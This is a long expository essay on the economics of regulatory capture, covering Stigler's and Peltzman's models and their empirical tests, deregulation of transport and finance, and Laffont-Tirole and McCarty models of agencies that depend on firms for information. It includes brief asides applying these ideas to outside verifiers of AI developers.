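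The model also implies that regulation should raise prices in industries that would otherwise be competitive and lower them in monopolies. William Jordan's 1972 survey of earlier studies, which Peltzman describes in Chicago Booth Review, supported only the first prediction. It found that regulation had typically raised prices where firms would otherwise have competed, mainly in transport, but had made no difference to prices in monopolies such as electricity. The corrected figures from Stigler and Friedland's electricity study do fit Peltzman's model, but are too uncertain to settle the matter.

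Growth should attract regulation too, because a larger surplus gives the regulator more to hand out. Peltzman noted that new regulation had often come to fast-growing industries: electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century, trucking and airlines in the 1930s and 1940s, natural gas in the 1950s, and cars and drugs in the 1960s. He called the pattern suggestive and did not test it.

Peltzman also expected consumers to do better where demand is elastic (buyers respond strongly to price) and where large-scale production is cheaper. In both cases a price cut helps consumers a lot and costs producers less. Farming seemed to fit, since buyers of food respond weakly to price and farm policy has long favoured producers. But airlines, trucking, railways and taxis did not show rising costs as they grew, and regulators ran all of them as cartels. Peltzman called this "obviously troublesome"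 for the prediction.

### Good times and bad times

Because regulators spread gains and losses across groups, Peltzman expected them to lean towards producers in a depression and towards consumers in a boom. When demand collapses, the monopoly price falls, but the regulator lets the actual price fall by less, so consumers bear part of the industry's loss. Peltzman used this to explain an apparent contradiction in American policy. The antitrust laws were supposed to protect competition, yet in the 1930s the government let industries agree on minimum prices through the National Recovery Administration and passed the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricted the discounts large buyers could get. In his view, the purpose of the antitrust laws shifts with the economy.

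Peltzman applied the same reasoning to tariffs and expected freer trade when demand grows, but later evidence goes against this. Rose (2013), in *The March of an Economic Idea*, compared trade barriers with the business cycle in more than 180 countries over about 40 years. He used six main measures of protection and five ways of separating booms from slumps, and only two of the thirty resulting estimates were statistically significant. In the deep recession of 2009, the number of new complaints against cheap imports was low.

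The American record before the Second World War looks more like Peltzman's prediction. Between 1890 and 1939, tariffs tended to be higher when unemployment was high, with a correlation of 0.35, but from 1950 to 2010 the correlation was −0.44. Rose found that richer economies, floating currencies and membership of the World Trade Organization did not explain the change. He suspected that economists had persuaded governments that protection is harmful, though he had no direct evidence. If he is right, Peltzman's model could not have predicted the change, because it takes political preferences as fixed. Rose's study covers only trade, so it does not show how a commission that sets electricity prices behaves in a recession.

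Peltzman also tried to explain why regulated prices change so rarely. When demand rises, a higher price becomes more profitable, but the regulator also has more to share with consumers, which is a reason to lower the price. The two pressures may cancel out. When costs rise, both pressures push the price up. Regulated prices should therefore stay fixed more often after a change in demand than after a change in costs.

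If regulators soften losses and share out gains, profits should also fluctuate less, and shares in a regulated firm should be less risky. Peltzman made what he called a crude test of this on American railway shares. Their prices varied 1.16 times as much as those of industrial companies before federal regulation began in 1887, and 0.85 times as much afterwards. Utility shares also became somewhat less sensitive to the general market. All the differences were in the direction he expected, but none was statistically significant.

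More careful studies give the idea some support. Binder and Norton (1999), in *Regulation, Profit Variability and Beta*, controlled for other influences on a share's sensitivity to the market, because regulation can alter those too, and found evidence consistent with buffering. Davidson, Rangan and Rosenstein (1997), in *Regulation and Systematic Risk in the Electric Utility Industry*, found such evidence only in years when the utilities' input prices were rising. Their result fits a regulator who protects firms from bad news, but it does not support the model's other requirement, that the regulator share out the gains from good news.

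In Peltzman's model, the regulator responds to lower costs or higher demand by allowing both higher profits and lower prices, so the most profitable regulated firms should tend to charge the least. High profits alone therefore do not show that an industry has captured its regulator. To show capture, a researcher has to estimate what prices and profits would have been without regulation.

### Why some customers pay for others

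Peltzman next let the regulator set separate prices for two groups of customers. The regulator does best when the last dollar of profit taken from each group loses it the same amount of support. If the cost of serving one group rises, the regulator therefore raises both prices, whereas a competitive market would raise only that group's price. As a result, customers who are expensive to serve pay less relative to their cost than customers who are cheap to serve. If one group pays less than its service costs and another makes up the difference, economists call this cross-subsidy.

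Suppose a town and a rural district have the same demand curve, but a unit costs $10 to supply in the town and $30 in the rural district. A monopolist would charge $55 in the town and $65 in the rural district, and competition would bring the prices down to $10 and $30. Suppose also that each group reacts to any price above $20, whatever it costs to serve them, and that w is 18 for both. The regulator then charges the town $23.50 and the rural district $24.50. The prices are almost equal, and rural customers pay less than it costs to serve them, while the industry still makes a profit overall.

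Peltzman's explanation of such prices requires only a difference in costs, whereas other writers had explained them as concessions to whichever consumers complained most loudly. Because his explanation does not depend on rural customers or train passengers having special political strength, it can explain why electricity or car insurance rates are similar in town and country.

His main test used air fares. The economist Theodore Keeler had estimated fares and costs on 29 American routes for 1968, when the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled prices. Longer flights cost less per mile because some costs are the same for every flight. Peltzman expected the Board to pass on only part of this saving, so the ratio of fare to cost would rise with distance. The ratio would also rise on short routes if airlines sought only profit, because they compete there with cars and trains. But another study suggested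 that airlines faced little such competition beyond 600 miles, so an airline seeking only profit would have no reason to keep raising the ratio on longer routes.

Peltzman therefore estimated the relationship separately for routes above and below 600 miles. In both cases, doubling the distance cut the cost per mile by about a sixth and raised the ratio of fare to cost by about an eighth. The Board had apparently spread about two-thirds of the saving from long flights across all fares. Peltzman called this strong support for his model over one of simple profit-seeking.

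When he repeated the test with Keeler's figures for 1974, the pattern was gone. Costs still fell with distance, but fares now fell at nearly the same rate. The Board had decided that fares should reflect costs, and had let fares for the shortest flights more than double while those for the longest rose by less than 30 per cent. Peltzman wrote that he would not pretend his model explained this. He suggested only that the Board's willingness to give up political support in this way might help explain why Congress and the White House were trying to reduce its powers. The test therefore supports the model for one year but contradicts it six years later, even though the agency was the same and the technology had changed little.

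Railways also did not fully fit the model. The Interstate Commerce Commission kept some short-haul rates below cost, as the model predicts, and several railways that specialised in short hauls went bankrupt. But a regulator who spreads losses among customers should also spread them among firms. The commission had the power to do this when it divided the revenue from journeys over several companies' lines, yet it did not use that power enough to prevent large differences between short-haul and long-haul companies. Peltzman also could not fully explain why the postage on a letter depended on its weight and not on how far it travelled.

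Cross-subsidy gives regulators a reason of their own to keep new firms out. In the example, a newcomer could charge town customers $15 and still make money, which would leave the regulator no surplus to spend on country customers. Stigler treated limits on entry as something the industry buys. In Peltzman's model, a regulator may want them even if the industry does not ask, so barriers to entry are weaker evidence of capture than in Stigler's theory.

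### No group takes everything

Peltzman's largest change to Stigler's theory is that the regulator divides the benefits among several groups. Producers may still get most of them, but rarely all, and officials have a reason to look for other groups to satisfy. According to Chicago Booth Review, Stigler eventually accepted that regulators serve a broader constituency than the firms they regulate. In ProMarket, Peltzman adds that any group outside the industry has to organise and apply pressure to get a share.

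By 1981 Peltzman expected that agencies would commonly serve several interests. He cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which stopped railways from abandoning unused track and equipment. This policy hurt both railways and truckers, so it made no sense if the commission existed to run a cartel for them. He described it as a huge tax on railway owners for the benefit of a few shippers.

Regulators can also bring an unwilling industry into the coalition, as pollution control showed. Paper mills had to spend heavily on it, yet members of Congress from districts with large mills did not oppose stricter limits. Robert Leone and John Jackson proposed that the rules had in effect bought off existing mills by imposing higher costs on new ones. They estimated gains of about $200 million, against losses of about $2 million. A law can therefore both reduce pollution and raise polluters' profits.

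The model also makes Carpenter and Moss's distinction between strong and weak capture more exact. Suppose an industry's pressure leads a regulator to set the price at $40 in the worked example. The capture is strong if firms would otherwise have competed and charged $20, because the public would be better off with no regulation. It is weak if a monopolist would otherwise have charged $60, because the public is then better off with the regulator. The regulator, the price and the political pressures may be identical in both cases. A body that sets no prices, such as an AI verifier, could balance groups in the same way if it depended on support from more than one side.

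Nobody can observe M directly for an actual agency, though. The model does not explain why one group has more political weight than another, or which groups the regulator has to consider. Stigler raised this with Peltzman, and Peltzman asked in a footnote why a regulator should not transfer money between electricity producers and peanut vendors. Peltzman left these questions open on purpose. He argued that economists who study consumers had learned a great deal by taking people's tastes as given and watching how they respond to changes in prices and income, and that students of regulation could do the same with political power. The model can therefore be tested only where costs or demand change and political power does not. He wrote that its usefulness awaited such tests, and that his own paper was "nearly devoid" of them.

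## Deregulation and other tests of the two theories

In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee considering how to reform railway and trucking regulation. The largest American railway by revenue, the Penn Central, had just filed for bankruptcy, and the economists on the committee wanted railways and truckers to compete more freely. The truckers and their union, the Teamsters, lobbied to keep the existing regulation. As Peltzman recalls in ProMarket, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives called everyone involved to a meeting at the White House. He told them that most congressmen had truckers and a Teamsters branch in their districts and that the committee had to drop the plan, which it did.

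That leader, Gerald Ford, was president by 1975 and wanted a transport deregulation bill within 18 months. Within five years, every item on the committee's old agenda had become law.

Stigler's theory explains the defeat of 1971 well. The truckers and their workers were organised and had a lot to lose, while the shippers who stood to gain hardly lobbied. But the theory does not explain the reversal, since consumers were as scattered and rationally ignorant in 1978 as in 1971. Peltzman's 1976 model does not help much either, because its regulator moves prices up or down to keep several groups content but never gives up the power to set them.

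Trucking was one of many cases of deregulation. In *Revisionism Revised?*, Levine (1981) lists others things the federal government had stopped regulating by then, including stockbrokers' fixed commissions, air fares and routes, communications equipment and cable television. He found the timing ironic because, as late as 1977, an economist could open an article by calling Stigler's view the most widely accepted in the profession. In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) recall that political scientists had expected "iron triangles" of agencies, industries and members of Congress to protect the old rules.

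### Becker's answer: waste weakens a policy's defenders

*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker 1983) models politics as a contest between groups that a policy subsidises and groups that it taxes. The outcome depends on the size of each group, how efficiently it turns effort into political pressure, and the policy's deadweight cost, which is the part of the taxed group's loss that nobody receives. A higher deadweight cost leads the subsidised group to apply less pressure and the taxed group to apply more.

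The hypothetical industry from the worked example of Peltzman's model shows why. It sells 100 − p units at price p, and each unit costs $20 to make.

| Price | Producers' profit | Buyers' loss | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $30 | $700 | $750 | $50 |
| $40 | $1,200 | $1,400 | $200 |
| $50 | $1,500 | $1,950 | $450 |
| $60 | $1,600 | $2,400 | $800 |

The waste comes from customers who would have paid more than $20 but don't buy at the higher price. Raising the price from $20 to $30 costs buyers $1.07 for every dollar that producers gain. Raising it from $50 to $60 costs them $4.50, so buyers have much more reason to fight that increase than producers have to demand it.

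Waste can also grow while the price stays the same. Suppose the regulator holds the price at $40, and the firms compete by offering extras that customers hardly value. If the extras raise the cost of a unit to $35, profit falls from $1,200 to $300. Buyers are barely better off, but the firms have only a quarter as much profit to defend.

Becker's theory also helps explain why governments leave most competitive industries alone, a question Peltzman's model had left open. *Summary of the Papers* (Baily, 1989) explains that a regulator who raises prices in a market that works well does a lot of damage and provokes opposition. Where the market works badly, regulation can help producers without hurting consumers much. Becker therefore expected governments to correct some market failures even though they respond only to pressure. He did not expect governments to be efficient, since a well-organised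 group can still win a wasteful subsidy.

Economists have seldom tested whether interest groups compete in the way Becker described. Ando, in *Do interest groups compete?*, studied the pressure that groups put on the US government over additions to the endangered species list. The groups responded to costs and benefits, as Becker assumed, but Ando found no support for the idea that they also respond to their opponents' pressure. Her result covers only one kind of decision, and it does little to weaken the part of the theory that matters most for deregulation, the effect of waste on each side's effort.

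### Peltzman's review of seven industries

In 1989 Peltzman asked whether the theory could explain deregulation. He reasoned that producers stop defending regulation once they no longer profit from it, so deregulation should have occurred in industries where those profits had disappeared. Baily summarizes Peltzman's verdict on each industry.

Airline deregulation fitted the theory. Because the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares, airlines competed by putting on more flights, many of them far from full. The share of seats filled fell from 63 per cent in the 1950s to 48 per cent in the early 1970s. Until the late 1960s regulation had been worth about 10 per cent of revenue to the companies and their employees, but by 1978 the companies were gaining nothing from it. Some still wanted to keep it, but Moot notes in *Economic Theories of Regulation and Electricity Restructuring* that United,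 the largest, supported deregulation.

Peltzman thought the railways fitted the theory very well. Regulation had protected them from competition, and in return they ran unprofitable passenger trains. Trucks then took much of their traffic. The government extended regulation to trucking, which preserved some of the railways' gains for a while. But by the early 1970s regulation was costing the railways money, and they supported ending it.

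The New York Stock Exchange had fixed its members' fees since the eighteenth century, with a federal agency's approval from the 1930s. Large institutions then began to trade in blocks of shares that cost brokers little to handle but earned them large fees. Brokers competed for this business by offering free research, and some institutions avoided the fees by trading elsewhere. The government also limited the interest that banks could pay, which did banks little harm until interest rates rose sharply in the late 1960s. Savers then moved their money to unregulated institutions that paid several percentage points more. Congress deregulated brokers' fees in 1975 and deposit rates in 1980 and 1982, when in Peltzman's view neither industry had much left to lose from deregulation.

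Oil looks like a counterexample because the government capped prices in the 1970s and later imposed a windfall profits tax, both of which hurt producers. Peltzman replied that quotas had favoured producers in earlier decades, and that American oil companies then gained a huge windfall when the exporting countries raised prices. The government made the companies share it with consumers, as his 1976 model would predict, but their profits were still higher than before.

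Long-distance telephone service fitted the public-interest theory better. AT&T's monopoly made some sense while calls travelled by cable. Microwave transmission allowed several companies to provide the service cheaply, and in 1969 regulators let a small firm, MCI, compete. The economic theory could explain that decision only if the regulators already foresaw the end of AT&T's gains, and Peltzman doubted that they did.

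The economic theory clearly failed to explain the deregulation of trucking. Unionised truck workers earned more than 30 per cent above what they could have expected otherwise, and their advantage was growing when Congress acted in 1980. In a passage that Moot quotes, Peltzman wrote that there was "simply no way I know of" to reconcile this with any version of the theory. The trucking companies were doing less well than their workers, but he did not think that explained enough. The public-interest theory in its usual form did no better, because trucking had never had a market failure that could first justify regulation and then disappear.

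Peltzman counted five of the seven industries as fitting the theory. Roger Noll and Levine, two discussants at the meeting where he presented the paper, disputed the count. They argued that the gains from regulation had been rising in airlines and telecommunications when deregulation came, and that the railways had been losing money for years beforehand. The airline objection is more damaging, because it turns one of Peltzman's best cases into another failure like trucking. The railway objection concerns timing. A theory that regulation will end some time after its gains disappear is hard to refute, because almost any delay is compatible with it.

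Even Peltzman's account of the airline case gives little reason to prefer his theory to the public-interest theory. Half-empty planes were bad for both airlines and the public, so a government that cared only about the public would also have wanted to end the system. Trucking is a better test of the two theories, because Congress sided with the public while workers were still gaining from regulation and the public was losing. Levine had suggested a version of the public-interest theory that can explain this. In his version, Congress and its agencies may try to serve the general welfare but are sometimes misled by private interests, and their mistakes tend to be discovered and corrected. Trucking regulation could have been such a mistake from the start.

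### Ideas, leaders and the distribution of costs

Derthick and Quirk studied airlines, trucking and telecommunications, and gave more weight to economic analysis and the people who used it. As McDonnell summarises their account in *What caused airline deregulation*, industries had captured the agencies. Politicians then used congressional hearings to attack the agencies for protecting the firms, and reformers such as the economist Alfred Kahn, who became head of the Civil Aeronautics Board, carried out deregulation from inside the agencies.

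According to a Hoover Institution account, five circumstances made airline deregulation possible. Economists had worked out the reform in advance, some officials inside the agency dissented, a consumer movement was forming, the organised defenders of regulation had split, and Senator Edward Kennedy had hired Stephen Breyer, a lawyer who pushed the issue. Only the first would have been easy to foresee.

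Transport economists had recommended the same reforms well before 1971, so ideas alone could not have been enough to bring about deregulation. Peltzman thinks reform came when it did because the existing system had become too expensive. Rising inflation made it valuable for a president to point to falling prices in a large industry. The government had also taken over the Penn Central and was covering billions of dollars in losses. Congress could have responded to these pressures by continuing to pay subsidies or by tightening the rules, but the economists' work made deregulation an obvious alternative. Derthick and Quirk also examined areas where reform made less progress, including milk marketing and shipping, so a good economic argument does not succeed everywhere.

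In *The Politics of Regulation*, the political scientist Wilson (1980) sorted such cases by whether the costs and the benefits of a proposed policy would each fall on a small group or be spread over many people. He had sent his students to study how individual agencies worked, partly to test capture theories that he thought misguided. The examples below come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

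| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs spread** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Stigler's theory describes client politics, in which a few firms gain a lot and everyone else loses a little. Airline and trucking deregulation were examples of entrepreneurial politics, because the costs fell on organised producers and the benefits went to travellers and shoppers. Such a policy needs someone like Kennedy to champion people who have not organised, in return for votes or reputation. A law requiring AI developers to accept outside verifiers would also be entrepreneurial politics, since a few companies would bear the cost and the public would share the benefit.

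Wilson's scheme identifies who is likely to fight over a policy, but is much less informative about who will win. It doesn't explain, for example, why a political entrepreneur would succeed in trucking and fail in milk. Moot, a lawyer who represents electricity companies, thinks the cost of information is part of the answer. In his example, 24 American states let customers choose their electricity supplier in the late 1990s, although most established companies had at first opposed this. By 2001 the companies were in favour, yet no state passed such a law after 2000 and eight delayed, suspended or repealed theirs.

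Both times, policy moved against the producers' wishes. Moot argues that voters could easily see what was at stake. In the 1990s regulated rates were far above market prices, so politicians could promise an immediate cut. After California's blackouts and soaring prices in 2000 and 2001, everyone could also see the danger, and in most regions the promised saving had disappeared. The companies still influenced the details, and although they could not stop the laws of the 1990s, they limited what those laws cost them.

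### What it takes to prove capture

Most of this evidence concerns who gained from a policy and who lost. Carpenter and Moss argue that this is not enough to establish capture. Anyone who claims capture has to commit to an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry deliberately acted in ways that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift.

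Evidence of a motive does not prove that someone acted on it. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a father who is murdered a few days after neighbours heard him quarrelling with his son. They write that the police should take an interest in the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone. They also cite Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

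Their example is a federal rule that limits cotton dust in the workplace. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that the large firms had stopped asking for changes to the rule once they complied with it. He took this as another case of established firms favouring a regulation because its cost keeps newcomers out. The firms may well have liked that effect, but they could also have stayed quiet because American laws are hard to change, because the public supported the rule, or out of inertia. To show capture, Viscusi would have needed evidence that the rule served the public badly and that the firms had worked to make it so. A favourable safety report on an AI model raises the same difficulty, because the developer will be pleased with it whether the verifier was lenient or the model was safe.

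Few cases could pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest among American agencies. In 1975 a senior Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that agencies like the Board had generally used their discretion to favour the firms they regulated, but Carpenter and Moss consider proof of the airlines' own part in this elusive. Wallach, in a review of their book, concludes that probably no case meets the standard without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that the test will miss some real capture, and consider false accusations the more common error. The test is reasonable for a historian judging whether an agency was captured, but a legislature deciding who should pay an inspector needs it less, because it can guard against a risk before anyone has proved that harm occurred.

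### Peltzman's later restatement

Stigler did not give up a strong claim easily. As a doctoral student, Peltzman found that federal deposit insurance had substantially reduced the number of new banks. Stigler, who still believed that regulation had little effect, told him to come back in six months "with the right answer", and relented only when Peltzman could not get one from the data. Peltzman tells this story in a 2022 essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist. In the same essay, he calls the captured regulator of Stigler's 1971 paper "overstated but highly provocative".

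Peltzman's main reason is the wave of laws on pollution, workplace safety, pensions and consumer products that was under way when Stigler published. These laws each covered many industries, which invariably resisted them. Peltzman also mentions "reverse capture", in which the regulator creates the industry, as with biofuels. He now counts deregulation against the theory too, because it went ahead in transport and stockbroking despite significant resistance from the firms. This is hard to reconcile with his 1989 argument that airlines and brokers had little left to defend.

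In ProMarket, Peltzman suggests why firms might resist both new regulation and deregulation. They learn how to deal with a particular set of institutions, and a large change in either direction makes that knowledge worthless. The same knowledge gives them an advantage once an agency is established. Rules can favour them in other ways. Peltzman notes that large companies can bear the cost of drug approval more easily than small ones, and that many small banks closed under the financial reforms of 2010.

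Peltzman's restatement is therefore much weaker than Stigler's "rule". He holds that industries often, perhaps mainly, oppose new regulation, but that once it exists they usually play a prominent role in what the agency does.

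## How overseers come to depend on firms for information

Firms may be so prominent in agencies partly because an agency needs information that only the firms have. A commission that sets electricity prices has to know what electricity costs to produce, and the power company's managers know that better than anyone. Stigler paid little attention to this problem, and the regulator in Peltzman's model already knows the industry's costs.

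Stigler and Peltzman also treated the legislature and the agency as one actor. In practice, the agency's staff work on the industry full time and know more about it than the legislature, though less than the firm. Economists call such gaps information asymmetries. The agency can therefore help a firm by not telling the legislature what it has found.

### Laffont and Tirole's model

The French economists Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled this kind of silence, and a journal published their paper in 1991. The model has three actors: a monopoly firm, an agency that investigates it, and Congress, which decides what to pay them both. It runs as follows:

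1. The firm learns whether its technology makes it a low-cost or a high-cost producer. Its managers can also reduce costs by working harder, but nobody outside the firm can observe their effort.
2. The agency investigates. Sometimes it finds proof of which type the firm is, and otherwise it finds nothing.
3. Congress announces how it will pay the firm and the agency. The payments can depend on the firm's recorded costs, its output and the agency's report.
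4. The firm may offer the agency something to hide its proof.
5. The agency reports. It can hide proof but cannot forge it, so it either shows what it has or claims to have found nothing. The firm then produces, and Congress pays.

Congress needs the service, so without proof of the firm's costs it has to offer terms that even a high-cost firm could accept. A low-cost firm can accept the same terms and keep the difference as rent. If the agency proves that the firm's costs are low, Congress can cut the payment and eliminate the rent. A high-cost firm earns no rent either way, so it has no reason to hide its costs.

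The firm can reward officials for staying silent in several ways. Cash bribes are possible but uncommon. Officials may hope for a job in the industry later, or go easy on people they know and like. A firm can also refrain from criticising the agency in public, or give campaign money to politicians with power over it. All these methods waste some of what the firm spends. For example, an official would value a dinner less than the money spent on it, and a cash bribe could get both sides prosecuted.

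As an illustration, suppose that hiding the proof is worth 10 to the firm, and that each unit it passes to the agency is worth 0.8 to the agency. The firm would spend up to 10, so the agency could gain up to 8 by staying silent. Congress must therefore pay the agency at least 8 more for showing the proof than for reporting nothing. In general, the reward must be at least

R/(1 + λ)

where R is the firm's gain from hiding the proof and λ is the extra amount it must spend to give the agency one unit of benefit. Here λ is 0.25, because the firm has to spend 1.25 to deliver 1.

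Disclosure saves Congress the 10 that the firm would have kept, but the reward uses up 8 of that, leaving Congress only 2 better off. If each unit were worth just 0.2 to the agency, a reward of 2 would be enough and Congress would keep 8. Laws against gifts and favours are therefore useful even if they don't stop all of them, because they reduce the reward needed to keep the agency honest. Congress can also reward an agency by sparing it budget cuts, reorganisation or embarrassing hearings, which may work as well as money.

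### Why fear of capture leads to blunter rules

Congress can also reduce the firm's reward for secrecy by reimbursing more of its costs. Suppose that a job costs a low-cost firm 90 and a high-cost firm 100 before the managers make any effort to save. If Congress pays a fixed price, the firm keeps whatever it saves, and a low-cost firm is 10 better off than a high-cost one. If Congress instead reimburses half of the firm's costs, the advantage falls to 5. If it reimburses all of them, the firm gains nothing from secrecy, but its managers have no reason to economise.

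| Share of savings the firm keeps | Firm's gain from hiding proof | Reward needed for disclosure | Costs cut by managers' effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Half | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if the agency were perfectly honest, Congress would somewhat weaken the firm's incentives to cut costs when it had no proof of the firm's true costs, because weaker incentives reduce the rent a low-cost firm earns. Laffont and Tirole show that the risk of collusion leads Congress to weaken them further. The contract moves closer to simple reimbursement, and the public pays for some waste that a fixed price would have prevented. A low-cost firm also loses, because it earns a smaller rent whenever the agency really has found nothing. The firm would be better off if it could not influence the agency.

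If the public can do without the service, Congress can take the more drastic step of offering only what a low-cost firm would accept and letting a high-cost firm close. The low-cost firm then earns no rent, and in this simple version Congress doesn't need the agency's report. The easier it is for interest groups to influence the agency, the more attractive this option becomes.

A similar argument gives another explanation for the uniform prices that Peltzman attributed to political balancing. Suppose one of two customer groups is slightly cheaper to serve, but only the firm can tell Congress which. If prices followed costs, the more expensive group could pay the firm to say that it was the cheaper one. Congress prevents this by setting the same price for both. If the cost difference is large, lying costs the firm too much, so Congress can safely set separate prices.

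Fear of capture can therefore justify rules that give an agency little discretion, even though such rules leave some of its knowledge unused. That fear also makes capture hard to detect. In the main version of the model, nobody pays a bribe if Congress sets the rewards correctly, so an investigator would find no corruption even though the public would still be paying for the precautions against it.

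Others besides the firm can benefit from the agency's silence. Laffont and Tirole consider residents who want a factory to produce less because it pollutes. When Congress has no proof of the factory's costs, it chooses terms under which a high-cost factory produces less than it otherwise would, so the residents prefer Congress to remain uninformed. To give them less reason to influence the agency, Congress allows more output when it has no proof. This makes cost-cutting more valuable, so Congress strengthens the factory's incentives to cut costs, and the residents' pressure ends up increasing a low-cost factory's rent.

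Consumers who want more output have no influence in this model, because they gain from disclosure and the agency's only power is to hide information. The residents would have no influence either if they wanted the firm to clean up its pollution instead of producing less, because better information would lead to more cleanup. Organising would not remove this disadvantage, unlike the one Olson described. Laffont and Tirole note that consumers could help if they brought in information of their own.

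The model assumes that Congress wants only what is best for everyone, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification, since interest groups also influence its members. A Congress like that would never gain by limiting its own choices, so the model cannot explain why laws restrict what regulators may do. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989) examines how such restrictions affect a regulator's reasons to side with interest groups.

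Another assumption, which matters more for ordinary inspection, is that the agency's chance of finding proof depends only on its budget. In practice, it also depends on how much the firm cooperates.

### Expertise that only the firms have

An official may also not know which policy is right. A former official writing in ProMarket thinks Peltzman's model explains almost everything about regulation except the effects of this ignorance and of officials' cognitive biases. Rewarding disclosure would not help in such cases, because an agency cannot disclose proof it never had.

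In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014), the political scientist Nolan McCarty describes three positions in the debate over financial reform after the crisis of 2007–08. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks or separate investment banking from ordinary lending. Their opponents wanted the government to leave the industry's structure alone. The middle position, which largely prevailed in the Dodd-Frank Act, kept that structure but gave regulators more powers and resources to watch for risk and fraud. This option depends more than the others on what regulators can understand.

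*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty 2017) models a legislature that decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. In the model, only the firm knows what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about their effects only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The more complex the policy, the closer the outcome comes to what the firm wants.

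A simplified example, which is not McCarty's own, shows how this can happen without a bribe. Suppose a regulator wants a bank's risk to be at level 2, and the bank prefers 6. The bank can propose a rule whose effect is certain. The regulator can write its own rule, but because it understands the business poorly, it will miss its target by 2 and is equally likely to end up too high or too low. If the harm depends only on the size of the miss, the regulator will accept any proposal that keeps risk at 4 or below, since that does no more harm than its own rule would. If the business becomes so complex that the regulator would miss by 4, the bank can get its preferred level of 6.

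The regulator in this example always does the best it can for the public. When its likely error is 2, regulation still helps, because the bank would otherwise choose 6. According to Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, McCarty similarly argues that relying on the industry may sometimes be better for the public than banning an activity or leaving it unregulated. Complexity is therefore another reason a decision that favours a firm does not prove capture. Independent expertise would help, because a regulator whose likely error was only 1 would accept nothing above 3.

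In McCarty's 2017 model, a firm invests less in regulating itself when it and the agency want different things, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns to impose policies the firm dislikes. For example, if a bank develops a better way of measuring risk, its regulator may use the method to set a tighter limit. A stricter overseer may therefore have less to learn from. The same could happen to evaluators who rely on AI developers for access.

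In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai models an industry whose efforts change what a policymaker wants. Some of these efforts only win the policymaker over, while others also produce useful information. The hope of gaining influence can lead the industry to produce more of that information, so a policymaker who can't be influenced may receive less of it.

Complexity does not always make a regulator depend on firms for information. Moss and Carpenter cite American drug regulation as an exception, because regulation there produces enough information to outweigh the problem. Companies must test a new drug and give the regulator the results before they can sell it, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for them to volunteer what they know.

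### Agencies flooded with information

An agency can also receive far more information than its staff can use. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes this problem in American rulemaking, particularly at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). When the EPA drafts a rule on pollution or toxic substances, anyone may send it comments, and the law requires it to consider them all. Commenters don't have to be brief or explain why their submissions matter. Over the life of a rule, well-informed groups can send letters, memoranda, formal comments and petitions for reconsideration, and then go to court.

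Wagner uses "information capture" for cases in which a participant gains control over a rule through excessive information that is expensive to deal with. The participant can do this without persuading anyone, by supplying information until the others can no longer afford to take part. Public-interest groups tend to drop out first, because technical rules are expensive to follow and hard to explain to donors or journalists. The agency then loses the critics who could have told it which of the industry's points were weak.

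The 1970s reforms that opened government to the public contributed to this problem. Campaigners such as Ralph Nader wanted to end private deals between officials and insiders, and Congress responded with open records and wider rights to participate. Wagner blames the lack of any requirement to sort and condense information before submitting it, which she calls "filter failure", rather than openness itself. The courts worsened the problem by giving agencies and interest groups reasons to put as much as possible on the record.

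This can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure and firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone. But by Carpenter and Moss's definition, a company whose lawyers send 2,000 pages out of caution has not captured the agency, although the effect on the agency's staff may be the same as if it had.

Laffont and Tirole's remedy of rewarding disclosure would not help here, since the information is already public. Wagner proposes instead that courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has taken part. She would let agency experts develop a policy early on, without pressure from interest groups or the threat of lawsuits. She also proposes making firms compete, so that one company has a reason to expose what another has buried in its submission.

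### How much evidence there is

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the theory and evidence on capture, with an emphasis on utilities. The theories included models like Laffont and Tirole's, lobbying through information, and pressure through threats. Dal Bó called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". In 2014, Moss and Carpenter considered this still broadly correct, though less so than before.

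Most of the newer case studies they describe give reasons not to diagnose capture too readily. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers attributed this to established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had influenced the decision improperly. Every major group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported it. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The industry did influence the agency, but voters and legislators had also pushed it in the industry's favour and given it aims that were hard to reconcile. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees and public attention affected how mine safety rules were enforced, separately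 from the industry's influence.

None of these studies directly tests whether dependence on firms for information changes what an agency decides. Laffont and Tirole's mechanism has little empirical support. Carpenter and Moss note that the two economists' later book on their theory contains no empirical tests, and they doubt that such models apply to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy. A fair test would compare agencies that are easy to influence with agencies that aren't, and check whether legislatures give the first group less discretion.

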